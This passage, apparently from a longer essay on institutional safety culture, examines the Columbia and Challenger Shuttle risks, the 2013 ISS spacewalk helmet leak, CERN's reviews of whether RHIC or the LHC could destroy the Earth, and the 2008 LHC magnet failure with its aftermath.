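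NASA's original requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could damage the Shuttle. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, in its August 2003 report, found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 flights with usable pictures. Technicians repaired the damage after each landing, and managers came to regard foam as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece from the same part of the tank hit a booster. Managers asked for an analysis but let two more Shuttles fly before it was complete, the second of which was Columbia on its last flight.

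While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing, which would have required help from the Defense Department. Managers asked whether there was a formal requirement for the pictures, found none, and dropped the matter. The board observed that the engineers had to prove that the Shuttle was unsafe, when NASA should have required proof that it was safe. Thiokol's engineers had faced the same demand in 1986. Without pictures, Columbia's engineers relied on a computer model that NASA had calibrated with debris hundreds of times smaller.

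Pictures of the damage to Columbia's wing might have allowed NASA to save the crew. At the request of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA studied what it could have done if it had discovered the hole early in the flight, and concluded that a rescue by the Shuttle Atlantis would have been difficult but feasible.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's culture as much as the foam that struck the shuttle. Diane Vaughan, who had developed her theory of the normalization of deviance by studying Challenger, helped the board compare the two accidents, so its conclusion is not an independent test of that theory. But the records of foam loss and the engineers' requests for pictures of Columbia in orbit date from before anyone knew how the flight would end, and they show the same pattern. The public investigation of Challenger had led NASA to fix the booster joint, but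 it had much less lasting effect on how managers treated damage they had seen before.

### One in a hundred, or one in a hundred thousand

Feynman asked people in the Shuttle programme how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the vehicle and crew. Working engineers put it at around 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose one.

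The record of solid rockets already made the managers' figure implausible. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that great care might bring the risk just below 1 in 100. Each Shuttle had two boosters, so even the lower figure would have meant a risk of nearly 1 in 50 per flight. NASA replied that the figures came from unmanned rockets, and that with a crew on board the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

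The Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and NASA lost two, or about 1 in 68. If each flight carried a risk p, the chance of exactly two losses is

(135 × 134 ÷ 2) × p² × (1 − p)¹³³.

The probability of exactly two losses in the Shuttle's 135 flights is about 24% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, as engineers estimated, and about one in a million if it was 1 in 100,000, as managers estimated. The record therefore favours the engineers' figure by roughly 260,000 to 1.

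That comparison is biased towards the engineers, because Feynman collected the estimates after Challenger, when it was hard to be optimistic. A fairer test uses only the 110 later flights, one of which ended in disaster. The chance of exactly one loss is about 37% at the engineers' estimated rate and 0.11% at the managers', which still favours the engineers by more than 300 to 1. But the programme's two losses are too few to determine the true rate precisely. They are statistically compatible with any rate from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19 flights.

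Feynman suggested two explanations for the managers' confidence. They may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's success to keep its funding, or they may have sincerely believed their figure because they hardly communicated with their engineers. The first would be a particular danger for a state-run programme, but a company also has to please its customers. Engineers at Rocketdyne, the private manufacturer of the Shuttle's main engines, put the risk of engine failure at 1 in 10,000, much lower than the 1 in 300 estimated by NASA's own engineers at Marshall.

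NASA's standards slipped for the engines as they had for the boosters. Its original rule required two sample engines to each run for twice as long as the time it wanted to approve. NASA later applied the rule to individual parts. When turbine blades in a fuel pump cracked, it set their limit at 1,375 seconds at full power, the running time at which inspectors had first found a crack. In the spirit of the original rule, the limit would have been half that, about 690 seconds. The crack could have formed well before 1,375 seconds, since inspectors had last seen uncracked blades at 1,100, and later tests found cracks at 1,150.

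Feynman found no sign of falling standards in the Shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested every new version as a suspicious customer would, and programmers treated any error it found as a serious failure and investigated it, although managers had recently suggested cutting the tests to save money. The same government owned the software, the engines and the boosters, so state ownership cannot by itself explain why standards slipped in the engines and boosters. The independent testers are a more likely explanation for the difference.

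### Water in a spacesuit

NASA and the Russian, European, Japanese and Canadian space agencies operate the International Space Station under agreements among 15 nations. On 16 July 2013, Luca Parmitano, an Italian astronaut from the European agency, nearly drowned on a spacewalk. CBS News' *NASA vows to correct problems that led to dangerous EVA leak* called this the most serious known incident on a NASA spacewalk.

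A week earlier Parmitano had done another spacewalk in the same suit, and colleagues had found between half a litre and a litre of water in his helmet when he took it off. The crew decided that his drink bag had leaked. Mission control accepted this and told him to use a new bag. In fact, debris had blocked small holes in a device that separated water from the suit's air supply, and cooling water was getting into the air. NASA's *International Space Station (ISS) EVA Suit Water Intrusion* (2013), the report of its mishap board, found that nobody mentioned the water in either briefing before the next spacewalk.

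On 16 July a carbon dioxide sensor in Parmitano's suit failed after 38 minutes, much earlier than usual. Six minutes later he reported water on the back of his head and said he did not think it came from his drink bag. Mission control kept asking about the bag, and he began to doubt himself. Ten minutes after his first report he said firmly that the bag was not leaking, but three minutes after that the flight director still thought it was the likely source. Mission control ended the spacewalk 23 minutes after the first report. As Parmitano made his way back alone, water covered his eyes, nose and ears and interfered with his radio. He found the airlock by feeling along his safety cable. The helmet had taken in 1 to 1.5 litres of water.

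The mistake about the drink bag mattered because a bag holds only about a litre of water, so a leak from it would soon stop, whereas the suit's life-support system held more than four litres. NASA's board found no record of a drink bag leaking more than droplets during a spacewalk, although people throughout the programme believed that the bags leaked.

The board named five root causes:

- The programme put such emphasis on using astronauts' time for research that staff assumed it would refuse requests for anything else.
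- People believed that drink bags leaked.
- Flight controllers thought a formal investigation would take too much work and delay the next spacewalk.
- Nobody had applied what they knew about water in weightlessness to the suit's air supply. They expected it to stall the fan or run down the visor, when it actually clung to Parmitano's head.
- Ground teams had come to treat small amounts of water in helmets as normal.

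The last of these is normalization of deviance, which the board discussed with a former Shuttle astronaut during its inquiry. There had also been a precursor in August 2010, when another suit had a golf-ball-sized amount of water in the helmet and a failed carbon dioxide sensor. The suit's official hazard report listed fogging and loss of vision as dangers of water in the helmet, but not suffocation. NASA's last full revision of its list of ways the suit could fail came after the Challenger accident, and in 2013 budget cuts stopped an effort to update it.

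The pressure to save time continued after the accident. Staff sent the crew a procedure for drying the suit with a vacuum cleaner, but they had not tested it on working equipment. The suction drew pure oxygen from the suit's emergency tank, which could have started a fire. The board found that people felt they should use the crew's next free slot rather than take time to test the procedure. NASA filed no problem report on this second incident because the equipment had worked as designed.

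The board's chairman, Christopher Hansen, was the station programme's chief engineer, which made the inquiry less independent than those into the Shuttle accidents and may have softened its judgement of individuals. The board praised mission control for reacting quickly, but listed the delay in ending the spacewalk as one of three direct causes. It was frank about the organisation, warning that safety staff funded by a programme might want to please it and that contractors hesitated to challenge NASA's decisions. According to Universe Today, Hansen told reporters that nobody had hidden anything and that people had failed to understand how serious the leak was.

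NASA seems to have learned from the incident. In March 2022, astronauts found a thin film of water 8 to 10 inches across in a helmet after a spacewalk. This was much less water than in the earlier incident, but it still prompted an investigation. *ISS EVA80 EMU Water in the Helmet Failure and Associated Analytical Response* describes the investigation, which attributed the water to carryover from the suit's cooling system under heavy use.

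The multinational partnership made little difference to the 2013 leak. The suit, the airlock and mission control were all American, and none of the five root causes concerned a partner agency. Most of the communication failures the board criticised were within NASA, between flight controllers and engineers, and between the spacewalk office and the station programme. The suit's manufacturer in Connecticut had to pass information to mission control through a chain of telephone calls.

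The partnership did matter for other risks. Staff told the board that, despite American protests, Russian controllers had once docked a cargo ship whose antenna had failed to deploy. The docking damaged the ship, and one partner had accepted a risk to the whole station. Staff also said it was difficult to get Russian agreement to new emergency procedures. But a partner could provide a backup. After the leak, NASA had no American suit it could rely on for an urgent repair. The builders of the station's main airlock had intended it to work with Russian suits too, and American astronauts had once trained in those suits, but nobody had ever confirmed that astronauts could use the airlock in them.

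These examples are only a limited test of multinational management. The station's partners mostly run their own equipment, so they avoid many of the disagreements that would arise if several governments ran one system together.

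## CERN's review of whether its collider could destroy the Earth

CERN's member governments run one machine together. European states founded CERN, a physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. By 2008 it had 20 members, each with one vote on its governing council. Its main machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), accelerates protons or lead nuclei in opposite directions around a 27-kilometre ring and makes them collide. While CERN was building it, critics warned that a collision might destroy the Earth. CERN asked physicists to investigate, and they found no danger. Their evidence was strong by the end, but physicists had to replace their main argument about black holes twice between 1999 and 2008. CERN also chose most of the people who judged the evidence.

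### The feared outcomes

A black hole is a region where gravity is so strong that nothing can escape. Two protons colliding in the LHC have only about as much energy as two colliding mosquitoes, but they concentrate it in a space far smaller than an atom. Under Einstein's theory of gravity, that concentration is far too low to make a black hole. In some theories with extra dimensions of space, gravity becomes so much stronger at very short distances that the LHC could make microscopic black holes. Critics feared that one would settle inside the Earth and gradually absorb it.

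The second fear concerned strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain many strange quarks as well as the lighter up and down quarks found in protons and neutrons. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless because it would repel atomic nuclei, but a stable, negatively charged one would attract nuclei and turn them into more strange matter. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, estimated that this process would shrink the Earth to a ball about 100 metres in radius.

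Vacuum decay would be worse. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, in which case a violent enough disturbance might create a bubble of lower-energy space. The bubble would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

### The cosmic-ray argument

Physicists answered all three fears by pointing out that nature has been making similar collisions for billions of years. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some hit the Earth with far more energy than any accelerator can supply. Piet Hut and Martin Rees used them in 1983 to argue that colliders would not trigger vacuum decay. CERN's LHC Safety Assessment Group applied the argument to the LHC in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008).

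When a cosmic ray strikes a stationary proton, most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. The energy left for making new particles is approximately

available energy = √(2 × cosmic-ray energy × rest energy of the proton).

The LHC was designed to produce collisions of 14,000 GeV (billion electronvolts), and a proton's rest energy is about 0.94 GeV. A cosmic ray therefore needs 14,000² ÷ (2 × 0.94), or about 10⁸ GeV, to match an LHC collision. The most energetic cosmic rays have about a thousand times that energy.

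The next step is to count them:

- About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ cosmic rays with at least this energy hit each square centimetre of the Earth every second. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres, so the total is about 250,000 a second.
- Over the Earth's 4.5 billion years, or 1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds, this comes to about 3.5 × 10²² collisions.
- The LHC's two largest detectors expected about 10¹⁷ proton collisions each over their planned lifetimes, or 2 × 10¹⁷ together.

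Dividing the second figure by the third gives about 170,000, which Ellis and colleagues rounded to a hundred thousand complete LHC programmes. The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, and the visible universe contains about 10²² stars of similar size. By this reckoning, the equivalent of about 10³¹ LHC programmes has already occurred in nature.

The cosmic-ray argument works best against vacuum decay, because a bubble would spread regardless of how fast the colliding particles had been moving. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a weakness in the argument in 2005. Anyone able to count cosmic rays must live on a planet that has survived, so observers would see a surviving planet even if such disasters were common. They corrected for this by considering when planets form. If disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly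 late. They concluded that the risk from accelerators was less than one in a trillion per year.

### Strangelets and the first risk bounds

The first formal reviews were of an American machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which collides gold nuclei. In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed a letter from a reader, Walter Wagner, asking whether RHIC might make black holes. As the law professor Eric Johnson (2009) recounts in *The Black Hole Case*, the physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not, but that it might make strangelets. Wilczek thought a strangelet disaster implausible, but his remark alarmed the press. Brookhaven's director asked four physicists from universities and research institutes, including Wilczek, to write a report.

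*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by the physicists Jaffe, Busza and two colleagues, found that a disaster would require four unlikely things to be true: strange matter is stable in bulk, small lumps of it last long enough to do harm, their stable form has a negative charge, and RHIC can make them. The panel considered these theoretical reasons sufficient, but also cited evidence from the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it. Iron nuclei from space have struck iron on its surface about 10²⁸ times at the energies of earlier accelerators, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter.

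Dar and two other theorists at CERN noticed a flaw in the comparison with the Moon. A cosmic ray hitting the Moon throws its products forward at nearly the speed of light, so a strangelet among them would probably break up when it first hit a nucleus. RHIC's beams meet head-on with equal energy, so a strangelet made there might be almost at rest and survive.

Dar and colleagues therefore considered head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. These are rare, but they could leave slow strangelets in the gas from which stars form. A star that contained one would eventually explode or shine abnormally brightly. Since a typical galaxy has no more than about five supernovae per thousand years, they calculated that the chance of a dangerous strangelet was below 10⁻¹⁹ per gold collision. RHIC would make 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so the yearly risk was below 2 × 10⁻⁹.

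They mistakenly described this as showing that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. Over that period, a yearly risk of 2 × 10⁻⁹ produces one expected disaster and a 63% chance of at least one. The calculation established only that the Earth would probably not be destroyed early in such a run.

The supernova argument has a gap too. Jaffe's panel reported that it would fail if strangelets decayed after more than about a ten-millionth of a second. Strangelets made in space would decay before reaching a star, but one made at RHIC might last long enough to start converting matter. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, by the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent, lists other gaps, such as the possibility that strangelets break up at lower speeds than the CERN theorists had guessed. Jaffe and colleagues answered that these gaps weaken the evidence from cosmic rays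 but do not make dangerous strangelets more likely, because the theoretical arguments against such strangelets still hold.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, also objected to the way both groups had presented their figures. Over RHIC's planned ten years, the CERN theorists' main bound comes to 2 × 10⁻⁸. Kent multiplied this by the world population:

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120 expected deaths.

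Kent doubted that anyone would have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. The American panel's most cautious upper bound on the probability of catastrophe was 10⁻⁵, which allowed for 60,000 expected deaths. The first version of the panel's report gave a bound ten times higher, and the panel still described that bound as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

In a note added in 2015, Kent suggested how the panel might have gone wrong. If RHIC were almost certain to cause a disaster, then on the panel's most cautious assumptions cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or practically zero. But if RHIC's chance of causing a disaster were one in 10,000, the expected number of strangelets would be one, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be e⁻¹, or 37%. The Moon's survival therefore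 rules out a near-certain catastrophe at RHIC but is only weak evidence against a one-in-10,000 chance of one.

For comparison, Kent used a British nuclear waste standard that required the risk of events that might kill about five people to be below one in a million per year. This allows 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year. Dividing by the world population gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year for the risk of killing everyone. Counting future generations would lower this limit by a factor of ten million, though Kent acknowledged that people disagree about whether to count them.

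After Kent's criticism, the American panel removed the reassuring phrases, declined to say what level of risk was acceptable, and based its case on theory. Álvaro De Rújula, one of the CERN theorists, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. But insurers and regulators routinely multiply the size of a loss by its probability, and De Rújula's objection gives no reason to treat a larger loss differently. A better defence is that these figures were upper limits, and the true risk could well be zero. Kent accepted this. He complained that people had used the limits by themselves to reassure the public, and that in April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the uncorrected version of the report.

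By the time the LHC was nearly ready, several years of collisions at RHIC had supplied new evidence. The collisions produced particles in the proportions predicted by a model in which they form at about 1.6 trillion degrees, a temperature at which a strangelet would almost certainly fall apart. The LHC's collisions would be at least as hot and would contain a lower density of the protons and neutrons needed to build a strangelet. Ellis and colleagues concluded that the LHC was less likely than RHIC to make strangelets, and noted that its first thousand collisions of lead nuclei would be enough for an initial test of the model.

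### Black holes that might not evaporate

In 1999 Jaffe's panel dismissed black holes in a few lines, because gravity in RHIC's collisions would be weaker than the nuclear force by a factor of about 10²². The panel called an accelerator powerful enough to be even remotely dangerous "a pipe dream". Two years later the physicist Steven Giddings calculated that the LHC might make one black hole every second if space had extra dimensions of the right kind.

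CERN's director-general asked a panel of six physicists, one of them at CERN, to study the risks. In their 2003 report, they accepted that the LHC might make black holes but said these would evaporate. Stephen Hawking had calculated in 1974 that black holes give off radiation and lose mass, and that the smallest do so fastest. A black hole made by the LHC should last about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. But nobody had observed this radiation. In 2004 William Unruh, whose work had helped persuade physicists that it existed, wrote with Ralf Schützhold that its existence was still an open question. Unruh later told *The New York Times* that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate.

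Giddings then worked with Michelangelo Mangano of CERN to find out what would happen if black holes did not evaporate. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), they assumed this for the sake of argument, though they thought it would contradict basic quantum mechanics, because anything that colliding quarks can create should be able to decay back into similar particles.

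Under this assumption, the Earth's survival is no longer enough to show that the LHC is safe. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would cross the Earth in about 0.04 seconds. One made at the LHC could be much slower, because the momenta of the two colliding protons largely cancel. Most would still exceed the Earth's escape velocity of 11 kilometres per second, but Giddings and Mangano assumed that the Earth would capture some.

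Electric charge makes a large difference because a charged black hole loses energy as it passes through matter, like any other charged particle. The Earth would stop charged black holes with masses up to about 7,000 GeV, and the Sun could stop much heavier ones. If cosmic rays had been making charged, stable black holes, many would therefore have collected in the Earth and Sun, which have both survived for billions of years.

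A neutral black hole would pass through the Earth or the Sun almost unhindered, because gravity alone is too weak to stop it. A black hole made from colliding quarks would usually start out charged. It could lose that charge through a process that depends on quantum principles much like those behind Hawking radiation, which would make a black hole evaporate. It would therefore be very strange for a black hole to become neutral but never evaporate. The physicists could not strictly rule this out, so they turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, the compressed remains of dead stars, as objects dense enough to stop a neutral black hole.

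How fast a captured black hole would grow depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its strong, extra-dimensional form to its ordinary one. The authors call this distance the crossover radius. They assumed the fastest plausible growth inside the Earth and the slowest plausible growth inside a dense star, and reached two results:

- If the crossover radius is below about 20 nanometres (billionths of a metre), a black hole would take longer to grow dangerous inside the Earth than the solar system will last.
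- If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Every possible radius falls into at least one of these ranges, and radii between 1.5 and 20 nanometres fall into both. Johnson reports that in the most dangerous cases, those with only one extra dimension, the paper's shortest estimate of the time needed to destroy the Earth was 300,000 years. An uneventful first few years at the LHC would therefore provide almost no evidence about this danger, so the case for safety depends on evidence from stars.

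Neutron stars were imperfect evidence because their strong magnetic fields reduce the energy of incoming cosmic rays. White dwarfs are less dense and some also have strong fields, so Giddings and Mangano needed white dwarfs that were massive, old and only weakly magnetic, and they found eight. They also allowed for the possibility that the most energetic cosmic rays are mainly heavy nuclei, which would make fewer black holes, although evidence was increasingly against this.

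This argument is much better than the one from 2003 because it assumes Hawking was wrong and still finds no danger. Like LA-602, the Los Alamos report on igniting the air, it considers the worst case, but unlike that report it has evidence from real stars.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a careful argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how much this matters when the stakes are very high. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

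P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

P(X | A) is the probability of X if A is true. It is the only one of these quantities that a safety report can supply, because its writers cannot fully account for errors they haven't detected.

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that its argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. The case where the argument is sound adds about 10⁻⁹ to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. The total is therefore just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Even if the physicists had proved that a catastrophe was impossible as long as their argument was sound, the total would still be one in a million. To reduce it, they would have to make an error less likely or find another reason to expect safety if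 the argument fails.

An error rate of one in a thousand is not especially pessimistic. A study of medical research estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the best. Physics papers may have fewer errors, but Dar's calculation had about 30 steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the yearly risk the calculation was meant to establish. RHIC's safety case did turn out to have a flaw in its argument from survival, which Tegmark and Bostrom corrected after the collider had run for five years. In this case, the correction lowered the risk bound.

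Ord and colleagues then applied the formula to the LHC. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from it, the probability of it killing all 6.5 billion people then alive would have to be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only one in 10,000 arguments as good as CERN's were flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume such a low figure without a substantive argument, and concluded that the 2008 report should not end the assessment of the LHC's safety.

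The disagreement depends on P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, which nobody knows how to measure. Even if the argument about white dwarfs were wrong, a dangerous black hole would still require extra dimensions of the right kind, and it would have to be both stable and neutral. If each of these three conditions had a one in ten chance of holding after someone found a flaw, and they were independent, the chance of all three would be 0.1%, already below the limit. Most physicists would choose much smaller numbers. But the conditions may not be independent, because a failure of quantum theory surprising enough to prevent evaporation might also upset other expectations.

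Some people objected that the formula would forbid everything, since no one can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues replied that, without a plausible mechanism, dropping the pencil is as likely to end the world as not dropping it, so the two risks cancel. They also applied the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and the original estimate of one in a billion was right, the combined estimate would be about one in ten million.

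The formula also shows why several separate arguments are better than one. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for building their case in layers, with evaporation first, then electric charge, then the stars. The layers share some physics, so they are not fully independent, but the argument from the stars works even if the theory behind evaporation is wrong.

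### Who checked the argument

CERN formed its second review group in 2007 with five physicists. Johnson says all five came from CERN's own theory division, but a revised version of their report lists one of them, Igor Tkachev, at a Russian institute. Another member, Mangano, had co-written the group's most important source, a paper with Giddings. Giddings worked in California and had no official CERN post at the time, although CERN had approved him for a visiting position in 2006.

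CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, which advises its council, reviewed both documents in the spring of 2008, before the public or most other physicists could read them. Five physicists signed its assessment, including the Dutch Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft. Johnson noticed that the language grew more confident at each level. From the same evidence, Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever", the safety group found "no conceivable danger", and the committee said that the work excluded any possibility of danger. The committee also cited the survival of the Sun, which is not evidence about neutral black holes.

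Johnson is less fair in claiming that the safety group had abandoned the argument that black holes would evaporate. Ellis and colleagues still expected evaporation and used evidence from stars as a backup argument. But the history supports his broader complaint that physicists offered each new argument with the same certainty as the last. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) similarly notes that the safety case changed because earlier assurances turned out to be substantially mistaken. It also reports that John Ellis, a member of the safety group, told *Physics World* in 2010 that the reviews had no scientific motivation and were a "foregone conclusion".

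Publishing the documents allowed outsiders to criticize them. In August 2008 Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist who worked for the German government, argued that Giddings and Mangano had left a residual risk. He claimed that in one alternative model, a growing black hole might release as much energy as 12 megatons of TNT every second. He also argued that very small black holes might pass through white dwarfs, and suggested raising the LHC's energy gradually. Giddings and Mangano answered the claim about energy within 19 days, saying that Plaga had applied a formula inconsistently. Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms, who had devised the model, later joined a colleague in arguing that it posed no danger at the LHC. By late 2009, Johnson had found no reply from CERN to the argument about white dwarfs.

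Secrecy had kept outsiders from checking the wartime calculations of whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. CERN published its reasoning, so Kent, Plaga and Ord's group could criticise its physicists, as they had RHIC's, even though the physicists did not want their criticism. But publishing did not oblige CERN to answer them, and CERN never appointed a team to argue against the collider.

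Public funding may have made CERN's physicists less willing to admit doubt. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled a larger collider in Texas after spending $2 billion on it, and many physicists lost their jobs. Mangano told a conference in 2008 that most of CERN's member governments were desperately waiting for a chance to close the laboratory. That August, Ellis gave a talk to give colleagues at CERN "the ammunition" to convince others that the LHC was safe, and called its opponents "nuts". Many physicists had also seemed to Francesco Calogero, an Italian colleague, to care more about public relations than about presenting the facts objectively when RHIC's safety was in question in 2000.

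These attitudes fit poorly with the questioning approach that INSAG recommended for nuclear plants. But Giddings and Mangano took that approach when they spent months testing a possibility they considered almost absurd. They did so because outsiders kept asking about it, and CERN set up the 2007 group in response to questions from journalists and the public.

### The lawsuits

Several opponents tried to stop the LHC in court. A Swiss court dismissed a case in 2008 because CERN has legal immunity in its host states. The European Court of Human Rights refused a request for emergency measures in a short email that gave no reasons.

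Wagner, whose letter had started the RHIC controversy, sued in Hawaii with Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer. CERN was hard to bring before an American court, so they argued that the US government, which had helped pay for the LHC, should have prepared an environmental impact statement. Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case, *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al*, in 2008. According to Johnson, Gillmor found that American involvement was too limited to give the court jurisdiction, but wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists" and suggested that it belonged in politics.

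Three appeal judges upheld the dismissal in August 2010. According to Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010), they found that Wagner had not shown a "credible threat of harm" and that the US government did not control the LHC. A speculative fear was not enough to bring a case, so the judges did not have to decide whether Giddings and Mangano's argument about stars was correct.

In Germany, a plaintiff instead asked the courts to make the government use its membership of CERN to prevent the LHC from running at full power. Lower courts refused, and in early 2009 an appeal was before the Federal Constitutional Court. This was the most direct challenge to the people who could have stopped the collider, because CERN answered to its member governments and no outside regulator had authority over the risk.

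## CERN's 2008 magnet failure and its safety rules

The LHC had a serious accident on 19 September 2008, nine days after protons first circulated in the ring, when a faulty electrical joint failed. Nobody was injured, but the machine was out of action for 14 months. CERN then ran the collider at half its design energy because its engineers had found a related fault that they could not fix quickly. Few large projects have accepted years of lower performance to avoid a second accident, and CERN was better placed than most to accept the delay.

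### The failed joint

The LHC bends its beams with 1,232 superconducting magnets called dipoles. Liquid helium keeps them at 1.9 kelvin (about −271°C), cold enough for their coils to carry current without resistance. The ring has eight sectors, and the same current flows through all 154 dipoles in each. Technicians had soldered the cables together between magnets. A good joint has a resistance of about 0.35 nano-ohms (billionths of an ohm), so it produces very little heat.

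Protons enter the LHC at low energy, so the first beam needed only a small current. CERN had already tested seven of the sectors at higher currents, but not sector 3-4. On 19 September engineers were preparing that sector for beams of 5,000 GeV, with no beam in the machine, as CERN (2008) explained the next day. At about 8,700 amperes a joint overheated, and an electric arc burned through the vessel that held the helium. The dipoles in the sector have a combined inductance of about 15.4 henries, so they were storing

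½ × 15.4 × 8,700² ≈ 580 million joules,

or about the energy of 140 kg of TNT. Much of this went into the arcs.

About six tonnes of helium escaped and expanded inside the vacuum jacket that insulates the magnets. The pressure pushed some magnets off their supports. According to CERN's *Follow up of the incident of 19 September 2008 at the LHC* (2008), staff had to remove 53 magnets from the tunnel. Some needed only cleaning, but 39 needed new cores because the old ones were damaged or suspect.

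### What the inquiry found

CERN set up a task force of its own experts within days of the failure. In *The Sector 3-4 Incident*, Lebrun (2009) presented the task force's findings to a workshop the following February. The exact defect in the joint cannot be known because the arc destroyed it. Engineers could reproduce similar defects in the laboratory, but only by departing far from the assembly procedure. The most likely cause is therefore poor workmanship that the quality checks missed.

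The machine had recorded a warning. When engineers went back through the temperature data, they found that the helium near the joint had warmed slightly during a test at 7,000 amperes a few days earlier. From the amount of heat they estimated the joint's resistance at about 220 nano-ohms, some 600 times the normal value. The heat a joint produces is the square of the current times the resistance:

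7,000² × 220 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 11 watts.

A good joint would have produced about 0.02 watts. At Leningrad and on the Space Shuttle, people saw the warning signs and carried on, but at CERN nobody had looked for them. Inadequate monitoring, rather than normalization of deviance, explains the accident.

The automatic protection could not have detected the joint in time either. It cut the current when the voltage across the connections reached 1 volt. At 8,700 amperes, a resistance of 220 nano-ohms produces less than 0.002 volts, so the system could respond only once the joint was already failing. CERN's new system, which needed some 2,000 electronic crates and 160 km of cable, has a threshold of 0.0003 volts, which the same joint would have reached at about 1,400 amperes.

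The designers had also underestimated how fast helium could escape. They had sized the relief valves on the vacuum jacket for about 2 kg a second, but the actual rate was about ten times that. CERN decided to enlarge the openings eightfold in the sectors that were still cold, and eventually fortyfold everywhere, which would cope with twice the 2008 release. In its public summary in October, CERN had said that "the safety systems performed as expected", which was true only in the sense that the valves had worked as designed.

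Engineers applied the new measurements to the other sectors and found two more joints with far too much resistance, both inside magnets that manufacturers had supplied. Each magnet had reached full performance in its individual tests and had passed the tests of its whole sector, which gave CERN direct evidence that a magnet could pass every test with a bad joint inside it.

Helium displaces oxygen, so a release on this scale could have suffocated anyone nearby. CERN maintained from the start that its rules had kept people out of danger. Its director-general still appointed a second task force on the safety of people underground, and an outside committee reviewed that group's work (Hoppe, Manzlak and colleagues, 2009, *Report of the External Advisory Committee*). CERN had relied more on its own physicists and advisers in its review of black holes and strangelets.

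### Restarting at half energy

CERN first estimated a delay of at least two months. By January 2009 it was planning to restart that summer, according to CERN Courier's *Mobilizing for the LHC* (2009). Beams did not circulate again until 20 November 2009.

In 2009 engineers discovered a second fault. Copper surrounds each superconducting cable and can carry the current if the cable warms up and stops superconducting. In some joints, gaps in the solder interrupted the copper. These joints worked well in normal use, but if the cable beside one warmed up, the current would have no good path and could melt the joint. The new alarm did not fully solve the problem, because the current in a sector takes a minute or more to run down.

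CERN therefore limited each beam to 3,500 GeV instead of the 7,000 GeV it was designed for. The magnet current is roughly proportional to beam energy, and heat rises with the square of the current, so halving the energy cuts the heat to about a quarter. Collisions at this energy began on 30 March 2010. CERN planned to run for 18 to 24 months and then stop to rebuild the joints.

In January 2011 CERN postponed that shutdown for a year. The collider was working well, and physicists thought they might soon find the Higgs boson, a particle they had been seeking for decades. In 2012 CERN raised the energy to 4,000 GeV per beam, which increased the heating by about 30%. It announced the Higgs discovery that July. The repair began in February 2013 and took about two years. Staff reinforced more than 10,000 joints, and the LHC restarted in 2015 at 6,500 GeV per beam.

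So CERN ran the machine for about three years knowing that a fault could wreck it. NASA had done the same with the Shuttle's booster joints, but CERN's engineers understood how their fault would cause an accident, had estimated the current at which it became dangerous, and stayed below that level. NASA had no such understanding of its seals. The increase in 2012 is harder to defend. Steve Myers, CERN's director of accelerators, justified it partly by new measurements and partly by two good years of operation. The second reason is the kind of argument Feynman criticised after the Challenger accident.

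### Why CERN could afford to wait

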